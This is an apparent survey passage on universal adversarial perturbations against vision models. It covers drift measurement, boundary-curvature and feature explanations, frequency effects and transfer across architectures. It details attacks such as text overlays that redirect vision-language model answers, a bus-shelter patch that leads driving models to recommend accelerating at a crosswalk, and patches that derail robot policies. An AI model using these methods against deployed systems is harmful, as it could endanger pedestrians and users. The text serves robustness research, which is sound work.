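Several studies from 2026 measured how representations drift when the input changes, but none used universal perturbations. Lehmann and colleagues added clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite images. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted and rotated photographs and wrote text on them. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, varied the instructions given to language models, and Ismalej and colleagues used input-specific attacks on small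 networks for handwritten digits. The same methods can be used to measure drift under UAPs, but the measured values may differ.

Wani and colleagues compared each drift with the distances between 1,000 random pairs of unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, shifting, rescaling or rotating the image moved the embedding of the model's answer by 4% to 9% of the average distance between unrelated images. Writing "Answer is B" or a similar phrase on the image moved it by 78% of that distance. In Gemma-3-4B, the same kind of text moved it by only about 18%.

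They also report Cohen's $d$, the difference between the mean drift and the mean unrelated distance, divided by their pooled standard deviation. It was −3.9 for shifts and −0.34 for text. A value near zero can mean that the two distributions overlap heavily or that a few extreme cases have widened the spread. In this experiment, the standard deviation of the text drift was larger than its mean, so a tester should show the distribution too.

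The 78% comes from an embedding averaged over the words of a freely written answer, so a change of wording alone adds to it. Wani and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on other positions, including the last one before the answer begins. At that last position, the cosine similarity to the clean features was 0.87 for open questions and 0.92 for multiple-choice ones. The chosen option stayed the same for 81% of the text overlays, which suggests that features can change substantially without changing the answer. But the averages include cases where the answer did change. A UAP test should therefore report drift separately for images whose labels changed and images whose labels didn't.

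The controls separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its presence. An empty box of the same size changed 4.3% of answers, random letters changed 6.4%, and the misleading instruction changed 19.2%. Shuffling a UAP's pixels provides the same kind of control.

The satellite study contains the opposite case, in which CKA stays high while the predictions fail. Under the three kinds of corruption, CKA at the last layer averaged about 0.82 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those trained on ordinary photographs, but the satellite encoders lost about as much accuracy as the others. Across all 16 encoders, the heaviest cloud reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the satellite encoders' features barely move. High CKA alone can't establish this, because cloud may well shift many images in a similar direction. They also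 recorded each image's cosine similarity, which is the right measure for checking their conclusion.

They also relate each image's drift to the model's confidence, which is good practice. In the satellite encoders, about 14% of corrupted images both drifted more than the median distance and received a wrong label with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% in the encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

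Interpreting a drift score also requires a noise floor, the variation expected when nothing has changed. Lehmann and colleagues estimated one from random halves of the clean test set. Usama and Chang found a split-half CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, when the instructions were identical, and counted a layer as changed only if its CKA fell below 0.95. They put this threshold about 300 standard deviations below the floor. Their figures give about 16, which is still a wide margin. In a UAP test, the two halves contain different images, so CKA can't compare them directly. The tester should compute the clean-versus-altered score within each half, repeat this for many random splits, and report how much the two scores differ.

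Usama and Chang also trained linear classifiers to recognise the type of instruction from the features. These succeeded at every layer, including the many where CKA hardly changed. A constant shift would produce both results, since a linear classifier detects it easily and CKA subtracts it. The same check works for a UAP, with a linear classifier trained to distinguish clean features from altered ones and tested on new images.

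Feature drift and accuracy should always be measured on the same altered images, because an unequal comparison can make them appear to disagree. In the study of handwritten digits, Ismalej and colleagues trained networks to resist three kinds of attack and tested each network on the kind it was trained to resist. The networks that lost the least accuracy had the largest feature displacement, but they also faced a much weaker attack. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for another attack with the same nominal budget. When all the networks faced the same attack, the rankings by accuracy loss and feature displacement tended to agree.

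### What to report

- The model, the layers, and whether the features are averaged over positions.
- The number of images, how they were chosen, and whether the optimiser used any of them.
- The perturbation's largest change per pixel and its Euclidean length, with the fooling ratio on the same images.
- The mean cosine similarity and relative distance for the UAP, shuffled noise and an input-specific attack, next to the values for unrelated images.
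- CKA with its estimator, always together with the shared part of the movement.
- The participation ratio (centred or not), the similarity between altered images and the variance relative to clean features.
- Logit correlations for a classifier, or the matched-pair gap and the share of negative margins for an image-text model.
- Separate results for images whose output changed and images whose output didn't.
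- The variation between random halves of the images.

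## Why one pattern can override many images

A UAP with the usual budget has about 4% of the magnitude of an average image. Yet in Segment Anything's encoder, the features of altered images were much closer to those of the pattern than to those of the clean images. There are two explanations, one based on the shape of the decision boundary around different images and the other on what the pattern contains.

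### Boundaries that face the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal patterns with random noise. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$, and $d$ the number of values in the image. A random vector's component along $r(x)$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, so random noise needs a Euclidean length of roughly $\sqrt d\,\lVert r(x)\rVert$ to change the label. For CaffeNet, this is about 20,000 for most images. If the decision boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, the best universal pattern would need to be about as long, but the patterns they found had a length of 2,000.

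They then measured how much the directions have in common:

1. Compute $r(x)$ for each of $n$ images. It meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image.
2. Scale every $r(x)$ to length 1 and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $N$.
3. Compute the singular values of $N$. If a few are large and the rest small, the columns lie mostly in a small subspace.
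4. Repeat with random columns for comparison.

For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns are parallel and only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those of the random matrix fell slowly. To check that the shared directions matter, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space.

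A rough calculation gives a similar figure. CaffeNet's images have about 150,000 values, so a noise length of 20,000 implies that $r(x)$ is about 50 long. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions has a component along any given direction with a standard deviation of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100}=200$. If the boundary is flat, the label changes when the component along $r(x)$ exceeds 50, which happens about 40% of the time. The match is partly luck, because the columns of $N$ lie only partly in the 100 dimensions and the network has a thousand classes. But the calculation shows that a random choice stays below 50% because the component has the wrong sign on half of the images.

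The optimised pattern changed 85% of the labels, so it can't be just any vector from the shared subspace. The sum of many images' input-specific perturbations, scaled to the same length, changed far fewer labels than the optimised pattern.

### Curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved bounds for flat and curved boundaries. In the flat case, if every $r(x)$ has length 1 and lies in the same $m$-dimensional subspace, there is a vector $v$ of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ such that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, either $x+v$ or $x-v$ gets a new label. With $m=100$ and $\delta=0.2$, the bound is 82, or about 4,100 in CaffeNet's units. In deep networks, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes. With $m=1{,}000$, the bound rises to about 13,000, far above the 2,000 that is enough in practice.

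The flat model, like the linear classifier with four images, guarantees only that one of the two signs works on each image.

Curvature removes the problem with signs. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from the boundary, and the boundary curves around it like a circle of radius 50. A step at right angles to $r(x)$ would never reach a flat boundary, but it crosses this one after $\sqrt{50^2-49^2}\approx10$ units, and so does a step in the opposite direction. If the boundary curves this way along the same directions near most images, one vector can change most of their labels.

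The theorem for curved boundaries makes this precise. If the curvature is at least $\kappa$ along most directions in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists with a length of at most

$$\kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\kappa^{-1/2}.$$

The second term corresponds to the sideways step in the example. The first term accounts for the part of a random vector that points away from the boundary, and this part gets smaller as $m$ grows.

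To test this, the researchers measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 training images in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the results and kept the most curved directions. The boundary was also strongly curved along these directions near 1,000 other images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of labels, and were a fifth as long as random noise would have to be to do the same. The original algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of boundary normals, which ignores curvature, did worse.

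This is good evidence that curvature matters more than shared normals, at least on LeNet. There is less evidence for ImageNet networks. Cross-sections of CaffeNet's decision boundary were strongly curved along a universal pattern and almost flat along random directions, but the researchers didn't report fooling ratios for random vectors from a curved subspace of CaffeNet.

### What the curved directions do in normal use

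Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, examined the curved directions one class at a time. Moving images along a positively curved direction raised the score of one class until it overtook all the others, and adding or subtracting the direction usually had the same effect. In a CIFAR-10 network, a faint diamond pattern turned "deer" into "frog" either way. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had no effect over a wide range.

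The score curves for different images had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. If $\hat d$ is a curved direction of length 1 and $x_\perp$ the rest of the image, the score of class $c$ is therefore roughly

$$F_c(x)\approx G(x\cdot\hat d)+H(x_\perp).$$

Adding $s\hat d$ changes the score by $G(x\cdot\hat d+s)-G(x\cdot\hat d)$, which depends on the image $x$ only through $x\cdot\hat d$. This explains why the same pattern works on many images.

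Jetley and colleagues also reduced images to their components along selected directions. The networks kept much of their accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but far less with the same number of flat directions. When they restricted DeepFool to a subspace, it needed only small changes if the image was still recognisable after projection onto that subspace, and large changes otherwise. They concluded that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify normal images.

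On this account, curvature and features are two descriptions of the same thing, because the network detects a class along each strongly curved direction. The evidence for ImageNet networks is indirect, however. For these networks, Jetley and colleagues used the singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations in place of curvature, since the two gave the same trends on smaller networks.

### Comparing the logits

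The geometric tests don't show how a network responds to the pattern on its own. In their 2020 study of images and perturbations, Zhang and colleagues gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and their sum, and compared the three logit vectors using the Pearson correlation. They used the same photograph throughout, with "sea lion" as the target class for targeted perturbations:

| Perturbation | Sum compared with image alone | Sum compared with perturbation alone |
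|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | Low |
| Universal, targeted | Near zero | High |
| Universal, untargeted | Lower | Higher, but by a smaller margin |
| Input-specific | Higher | Low |

When the targeted universal pattern was added, the image influenced the logits about as little as random noise normally does. The researchers therefore describe the pattern as a feature and the image as noise. The short version of the study (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is titled *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*. An input-specific perturbation has no such features. It changes the label by interacting with one image, and much of the network's response to that image remains.

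The check on 1,000 pairs of photographs only partly supports the method, because in 555 pairs the summed image received neither photograph's label, so there was no dominant photograph to identify.

The pairs also show that the logits of two summed photographs are not just the sum of each photograph's logits. The logits of unrelated photographs are almost uncorrelated, so we can square the sum's correlation with each photograph and add the two squares to get the share of variation in the sum's logits that a linear combination of the two photographs' logits can explain. Based on the published means and standard deviations, this share is about 68% for the pairs with a winner and 56% for the others. The rest must come from interactions between the photographs. The additive formula of Jetley and colleagues can therefore hold only along selected directions, not for every pair of inputs.

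The main logit experiment used only one network, one photograph and one target class, and it covered only the last layer. The same group, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, later extended it to VGG-19's hidden layers and 100 images in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021). In the first few layers, the altered images' features were closer to those of the clean images, but in later layers they were closer to those of the universal pattern, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. With input-specific perturbations, the altered images' features had near-zero similarity to those of the perturbation alone at every layer, and the perturbation clearly affected the image's features only in later layers.

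Input-specific perturbations also help to separate the two explanations. Jetley and colleagues found that they also lie mainly along the curved directions, yet they don't act as features on their own. Lying in the shared directions is therefore not enough for a pattern to dominate an image. Universal patterns probably dominate because they are optimised over many images and so can't depend on what any one image contains.

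### What kind of feature the patterns contain

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal perturbations with ordinary, input-specific ones in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. All the perturbations were targeted and made with the same type of gradient method. The researchers mainly used ResNet-18 networks and ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi.

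The researchers first tested whether the effect is local. They cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a pattern, scaled them to equal Euclidean length and added each one separately to test images. The squares in which they could recognise the target, for example a bird's head, produced the target label most often. Input-specific perturbations had no recognisable parts. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye, so this result is less firm than the success rates. The weaker squares also contributed to the attack. When the change to each pixel was limited, blanking these squares or replacing them with copies of the best ones made the attack less successful.

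Next they shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping pixels around at the edges. Input-specific perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% once the shift exceeded eight pixels, while universal ones remained partly effective.

As Park and colleagues point out, universality alone may explain this. Let $T$ be a shift, $\delta$ the pattern and $\hat k$ the classifier's label. If the classifier isn't sensitive to shifts, then

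$$\hat k(x+T\delta)\approx\hat k(T^{-1}x+\delta).$$

The shifted photograph $T^{-1}x$ is also a natural image, so a universal pattern should work on it too. The shift test therefore provides little evidence about the kind of feature involved.

UAPs for the same network can have almost unrelated pixels, which the 2017 analysis attributed to the many dimensions of the curved subspace. Park and colleagues argue that comparing pixels is the wrong way to measure how similar UAPs are, because their patterns for a given target contained the same shapes in different places. Even when they added a penalty to make the patterns' hidden features differ, the patterns still looked alike. Both explanations can be true, since shifted copies of one detailed shape can span many dimensions. In that case, the network has fewer distinct weaknesses than the number of distinct patterns suggests.

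### What a new network can learn from them

The most informative of these experiments tests a well-known view of adversarial examples. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations consist of "non-robust features", which are real statistical clues to an image's class that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice them, but they help a network to classify new images. The test works as follows:

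1. Take a training image and choose a target class at random.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network assign the image to the target class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a dog with a "bird" perturbation counts as a bird.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

The visible content of the training images has no relation to their labels. If the new network still does better than chance, the perturbations must contain clues that also occur in real images. Park and colleagues ran the test with both kinds of perturbation:

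| Images and budget | Trained on input-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet groups, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet groups, 8/255 per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Chance accuracy is 10% in each case, so universal perturbations contain some useful information, but not much. By comparison, a ResNet-18 with fixed random features reaches more than 30% on the ImageNet groups when trained on correctly labelled images.

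Slight changes to ordinary visible features could account for part of even this small signal. To check, the researchers shifted the labels in a fixed order instead of choosing them at random, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy under the per-pixel limit fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance. They also multiplied a universal pattern by larger and larger factors, but an adversarially trained network, which relies more on robust features, didn't respond at any of these strengths. The patterns therefore consist mostly of non-robust features, even though people can recognise parts of them.

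The useful signal fades quickly as a perturbation has to work on more images. Accuracy fell from 74.5% with perturbations made for one image to 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Sharing the budget between images doesn't explain the fall, because perturbations made for one image with half the budget still gave 76.6%. Recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 images or more. This may also be why Jetley and colleagues saw no clear resemblance between their curved directions and the associated classes.

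These results show that people can see part of a UAP and that UAPs are of little use for learning, which complicates the idea that they are useful features people can't see. Optimising over many images may select the few clues that work against any background and discard the many subtle ones that depend on the image.

Another possible explanation for the low accuracy is that the test underestimates how much the original network depends on the patterns. If all the "bird" patterns contain the same few shapes, the new network can learn nothing about birds beyond those shapes. Using more separate patterns raised accuracy only slightly, but the extra patterns still looked alike. The low accuracy therefore shows that the patterns cover little of what distinguishes the classes, but it doesn't show that the original network depends on them only weakly.

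### Dominant labels

The two explanations also differ on why UAPs have dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to the labels occupying large regions of image space, which a pattern is likely to push images into.

The feature explanation is simpler. The pattern may just contain features of the dominant class, and the FG-UAP experiments support this, since the dominant label always matched the label of the pattern alone. A large region doesn't seem to be necessary, because targeted FG-UAPs on VGG-16 also sent most images to randomly chosen target classes. Region size may still influence which label becomes dominant when the pattern is untargeted. A simple test of this would be to compare the dominant labels with the labels that a network most often gives to images with strong random noise.

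But GoogLeNet had several dominant labels for perturbed images, and an image's original class influenced which one it received. This counts against the strongest version of the feature explanation, in which the pattern completely replaces the content of every image, because all images would then get the same label. The finding agrees with the logit results, where untargeted patterns dominated less than targeted ones.

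### Frequency

An image's low frequencies are its smooth areas and broad shapes, and its high frequencies are edges and fine texture. Most of the energy in a photograph is in the low and middle frequencies, while UAPs for convolutional networks have much more fine detail. Zhang and colleagues argued in their frequency study that this difference explains why such a faint pattern can outweigh a photograph.

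They combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, such a hybrid looks more like the photograph that supplied the low frequencies. VGG-19's accuracy was as follows, where the width is that of the central square in the frequency plane that counts as low:

| Width | High frequencies alone | Low frequencies alone | Hybrid, label of high-frequency image | Hybrid, label of low-frequency image |
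|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the two parts are almost equally useful alone. In the hybrid, the high-frequency image keeps most of its accuracy, while the low-frequency image loses nearly all of its. For an image 224 pixels wide, a central square of width 24 contains only about 1% of the frequency components, so the "high" part also includes the middle frequencies.

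The researchers also filtered the patterns during optimisation. Removing a central square of width 60 made the pattern harder to notice and lowered the fooling ratio on VGG-19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%. The ratio fell further on ResNet-152, from 86.7% to 78.4%. Forcing the patterns to be smooth made them much weaker, and the researchers concluded that a UAP must be high-frequency to work on most images.

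Images with a lot of fine detail should then be harder to override. In an attack on VGG-19 with "red panda" as the target class, the perturbation succeeded on about 40% of images in the most resistant classes, which had repeated textures such as peacock feathers, and on 100% in the least resistant, which had plain surfaces such as white washbasins. At one of VGG-19's middle layers, the perturbed and clean features had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for images with a lot of high-frequency content, compared with about zero for images with little.

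The statistic across all 1,000 classes is less convincing. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the rankings of classes by attack success and by frequency content. Two unrelated rankings of this length would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 unless the ranks were centred first, which the paper doesn't mention.

Steganography gives some independent support. In this task, one network hides a secret picture in a faint pattern, and another recovers it after the pattern is added to an unrelated photograph. These patterns were also high-frequency. The average error in the recovered picture was 1.85 when the pattern was added to plain images and 3.52 with photographs, but 98.33 with random noise, which has strong high frequencies. A faint signal is evidently easiest to recover at frequencies where the background has little energy.

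### Transformers and contrastively trained encoders

The frequency explanation may not apply to vision transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that four common attacks on transformers trained on CIFAR-10 act mainly through low and middle frequencies. Wani and colleagues restricted attacks on a vision-language model to either low or high frequencies, with a budget of 8/255. The attacks succeeded 79% and 82% of the time, respectively, so neither range was essential. But all these perturbations were input-specific, and the claim about high frequencies concerns only universal ones. Settling the question would require optimising low-pass and high-pass UAPs on a transformer.

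The untargeted patterns that Huang and colleagues made for CLIP look like buildings mixed with meaningless text, whereas untargeted patterns for classifiers usually have no recognisable content. As they used more surrogate encoders, the shapes became clearer and the attack became more successful. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resemble such images, so the training data influences what the patterns contain, as the feature explanation would predict.

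In the same study, CLIP encoders matched the building-like patterns with unrelated concepts, including objects related to cheese. Visual inspection may therefore not show what the encoder responds to, which also weakens the visual part of the locality test by Park and colleagues.

The boundary explanation is harder to apply to CLIP because CLIP has no decision boundaries until someone chooses the captions or class names. Huang and colleagues optimised their patterns without any text, yet the same pattern lowered performance on eight classification datasets with different classes. This is easier to explain if the pattern disrupts the embedding itself than if it exploits the boundaries between a particular set of classes.

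No published work seems to have repeated the singular-value test, the curvature measurements or the learning test on vision transformers or contrastively trained encoders. The logit test would be the easiest to adapt, by comparing the embeddings of the image, the pattern and their sum. The Segment Anything measurements are similar, but that attack's objective directly rewarded similarity between the pattern and the sum. Repeating those measurements on CLIP, with a pattern trained only to move images away from their clean embeddings, would show whether the pattern still dominates without that reward.

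## Measuring and explaining transfer across architectures

If a universal pattern works because it contains features, it should also fool other networks that respond to the same features. The results range from almost no loss of effect to complete loss, and part of this variation comes from how researchers measure transfer.

### Building and reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix for $n$ networks takes three steps:

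1. Make at least one pattern on each network, with the same budget, images and number of updates.
2. Add every pattern to the same test images and run them through every network.
3. Record $M_{ij}$, the success rate of the pattern made on network $i$ when network $j$ is the victim.

The diagonal holds the white-box results. The rest of row $i$ shows how well patterns from network $i$ transfer, and the rest of column $j$ shows how vulnerable network $j$ is to patterns made on other networks.

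Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published such a matrix for their six ImageNet classifiers, and it shows that success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. The pattern made on VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and every other network on more than 53%. CaffeNet's pattern fooled its own network on 93.3% of images but the two larger VGG networks on only about 40%.

A rate of 40% means little without a scale. Let $b_j$ be the fooling ratio of random noise of the same size on network $j$. A useful score is then

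$$R_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}-b_j}{M_{jj}-b_j},$$

which is 0 if the transferred pattern does no better than noise and 1 if it does as well as a pattern made on the victim. Noise changes about 9% of VGG-16's labels, and VGG-16's own pattern changes 78.3%. CaffeNet's pattern therefore scores $(40-9)/(78.3-9)\approx0.45$.

Targeted patterns transferred far less. In 2020, Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested a targeted pattern made on VGG-16. With the pattern added, VGG-19 assigned the target class to 13.7% of images, but networks from other families did so for under 0.1%. About 0.1% of images get the target label without the pattern, so the attack had no detectable effect outside the VGG family. A targeted pattern succeeds only if the victim associates it with the same class as the surrogate does, whereas any disruption of the victim is enough for an untargeted one.

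### Choosing the denominator

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* contains two matrices for three driving models, and a small slip in them changes the conclusions. The attack used patches, which replace one region of the scene completely instead of changing every pixel slightly. In one simulated scenario, the patch hung on a bus shelter and the aim was to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crossed. The model did so in these shares of video frames:

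| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers define the transfer rate as $M_{ij}/M_{ii}$, the share of a patch's original success that survives on another model. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, this is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the published figure is 0.85, which results from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. The same error appears in the highway matrix, where 0.87 should be 1.01.

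The study ranks the models by their column averages, with Dolphins the most vulnerable and OmniDrive the least. Correcting the slip raises OmniDrive's average at the crosswalk from 0.81 to 0.89, making it the most vulnerable of the three. This weakens the study's explanation that OmniDrive's different vision encoder partly isolates it from the other models' patches.

I would not put much weight on the corrected ranking either, because averaging a column of these ratios mixes rates divided by different numbers.

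The raw rates avoid this problem. On average, the other models' patches succeeded in 63.5% of frames on Dolphins, 65.2% on OmniDrive and 65.3% on LeapVAD. Each entry comes from only five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames each, so differences this small aren't meaningful.

The more reliable result is that all six transferred patches worked in 58% to 72% of frames, but it still needs two controls. The rates aren't adjusted for the unsafe recommendations that the models made with no patch in view, and the protocol doesn't include a random patch of the same size, which might distract a model by itself.

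### Controls and budgets

Transfer studies use such different perturbation budgets that their headline success rates are rarely comparable. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a default of 32/255, while 10/255 or 12/255 is more usual. Its targeted attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers succeeded on 96.3% of images at that default, 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. No formula converts the rate at one budget to the rate at another, so a fair comparison requires rerunning every attack at the same budget.

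Several other conditions need to match or at least appear in the report:

- The image size. Enlarging a pattern made at 224 pixels for a victim that takes 448 smooths its fine detail, which may weaken it for reasons unrelated to architecture.
- The chance level. If accuracy on ten classes falls from 95% to pure guessing, the relative fall is 89%, so an attack can't do much better than that on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the ceiling is close to 100%.
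- The variation between patterns. Two runs on one surrogate can give nearly unrelated patterns, so a matrix with one pattern per row can't separate the surrogate's effect from luck.
- The choice of surrogate. A tester who tries many surrogates and reports the one that did best on the victim has used the victim to select the attack, and needs a fresh victim for the final score.

### Why features carry over

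Networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar features in their early layers, such as edges, colours and simple textures. Their middle layers tend to learn related features, such as repeated patterns and parts of objects. The last layers depend more on the list of classes and the training objective. Targeted transfer requires the last layers to agree too, which fits its near-total failure between architecture families in 2020 tests.

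One can measure how much two models share by passing the same images through both and fitting a linear map from the surrogate's features to the victim's. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the victim's features that the map explains. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted such a map for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, and found an $R^2$ of about 0.654.

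They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction in each feature space so that the images' scores along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. The best pairs of directions had correlations close to 1. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems because the method, like CKA, overstates similarity when there are few images, and because two directions can correlate perfectly while accounting for almost none of the variance in their feature spaces.

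### The linear-alignment bound

From this similarity, Lu and colleagues derive a guarantee that a large change in the surrogate's features causes some change in the victim's. Let $z(x)$ be the surrogate's features for image $x$ and $g(x)$ the victim's, both written as rows. Assume that

$$g(x)=z(x)A+e(x),$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $e(x)$ is the residual, the part that the linear map misses. Let $\tilde x$ be the altered image, and write $\Delta z$, $\Delta g$ and $\Delta e$ for the changes from $x$ to $\tilde x$. Subtracting the equation for $x$ from the one for $\tilde x$ gives

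$$\Delta g=\Delta z\,A+\Delta e .$$

The sum of two vectors is at least as long as the first minus the length of the second, so

$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\ \ge\ \lVert\Delta z\,A\rVert_2-\lVert\Delta e\rVert_2 .$$

A matrix rotates a vector, stretches it along perpendicular axes by its singular values, and rotates it again. Rotations don't affect length, and for a square matrix no axis is stretched by less than the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. If the residual never changes by more than $\varepsilon_E$, it follows that

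$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2-\varepsilon_E .$$

Take two features and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

so that $\sigma_{\min}(A)=0.5$. If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by 4 and the residual changes by at most 0.5, the victim's features must shift by at least $0.5\times4-0.5=1.5$. If the residual can change by 3, the bound is −1, which says nothing, since no length is negative.

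The bound is also uninformative whenever the victim is insensitive to even one direction in the surrogate's feature space. If the 0.5 in the matrix were 0, $\sigma_{\min}$ would be 0 however large the other entry was. A patch could still do plenty of harm, because the bound covers the worst direction and an attack may well use a better one. For example, a shift of 4 along the first feature would still move the victim's features by 8 before the residual is included.

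The evidence that the robot models are aligned is also a reason to doubt that the bound is informative for them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two models share a low-dimensional subspace. If the map works mainly through a few dimensions, its other singular values are small and $\sigma_{\min}$ is near zero. Lu and colleagues did not measure $\sigma_{\min}$ or $\varepsilon_E$.

The $R^2$ gives some idea of the residual's size. If the victim's features are scaled to a total variance of 1, the residual has a variance of 0.346, and the residuals of two unrelated images differ by about $\sqrt{2\times0.346}\approx0.83$, compared with $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for the features. If a patch changed the residual as much as switching to an unrelated image would, the first term of the bound would have to exceed 0.83, over half the usual distance between two images. The change could be larger, because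 a good fit on normal images doesn't constrain the residual on patched ones. An optimiser searches for changes to which the surrogate is unusually sensitive, and the two models may agree least on those changes.

A second version of the bound uses the sum of absolute changes, which the attack maximises. Its coefficient is $\sigma_{\min}(A)/\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, so with 4,096 features it is 64 times smaller.

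A more direct test than either bound is to fit $A$ on clean images, add the patch to new ones, and compare the predicted shift $\Delta z\,A$ with the measured shift $\Delta g$. Good agreement would show that the patch transfers through the shared linear structure. Even then, a shift in the victim's features may not change what the robot does.

### The robot patch

The attack itself doesn't depend on the bound. It optimises a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the camera image, under random positions, skews and rotations. The main objective adds the sum of absolute feature changes to a contrastive loss. With $z_i$ for the clean features of image $i$ and $\tilde z_i$ for the patched ones, the contrastive part is

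$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^N\exp(\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau)} .$$

The clean image is the anchor, and the attack raises the loss.

The experiments used batches of only two images, which makes the loss easy to follow. For image 1 it reduces to

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big([\cos(z_1,\tilde z_2)-\cos(z_1,\tilde z_1)]/\tau\big)\Big),$$

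with $\tau=0.07$. Suppose the clean image has a similarity of 0.95 with its own patched version and 0.50 with the other one. The loss is then about 0.002 and almost flat, so it gives the optimiser little to work with at the start. If the patch makes both patched images identical, the loss is $\log2\approx0.69$. To get beyond that, the clean image has to resemble the other patched image more than its own.

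The method has three additions meant to help transfer. Before each round of patch updates, it adds a faint perturbation to each image that counteracts the patch, so the patch is trained under harder conditions, much as in DM-UAP. Another loss increases attention from the instruction's words to the patch. The third addition moves the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from the actual instruction.

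All the patches came from versions of one surrogate, OpenVLA-7B, with either simulated or real-world training footage. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed in simulation, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. OpenVLA-oft-w is a single model trained on four groups of tasks, and OpenVLA-oft refers to four models, each trained on one group.

| Victim | No patch | Best earlier patch, simulated footage | New patch, simulated footage | Best earlier patch, real footage | New patch, real footage |
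|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The first two victims were made by training the surrogate further with a different recipe. π0 has a different backbone, training data and way of producing actions, and the attack has little effect on it. Its success rate drops from 92% to 86%, about as much as OpenVLA's did with a random noise patch (76.5% to 71.7%). Without a noise patch test on π0, it is unclear how much of the six-point drop comes from the optimisation.

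On OpenVLA-oft with real footage, removing the contrastive loss raised the robot's success rate from 61.5% to 70.75%, while removing the absolute feature change raised it only to 64.0%. Removing both raised it to 85.75%. Lu and colleagues say the contrastive loss steers the feature shift towards directions that the models share. The ablation supports including the loss but not this explanation, since the loss formula includes neither the victim model nor shared directions.

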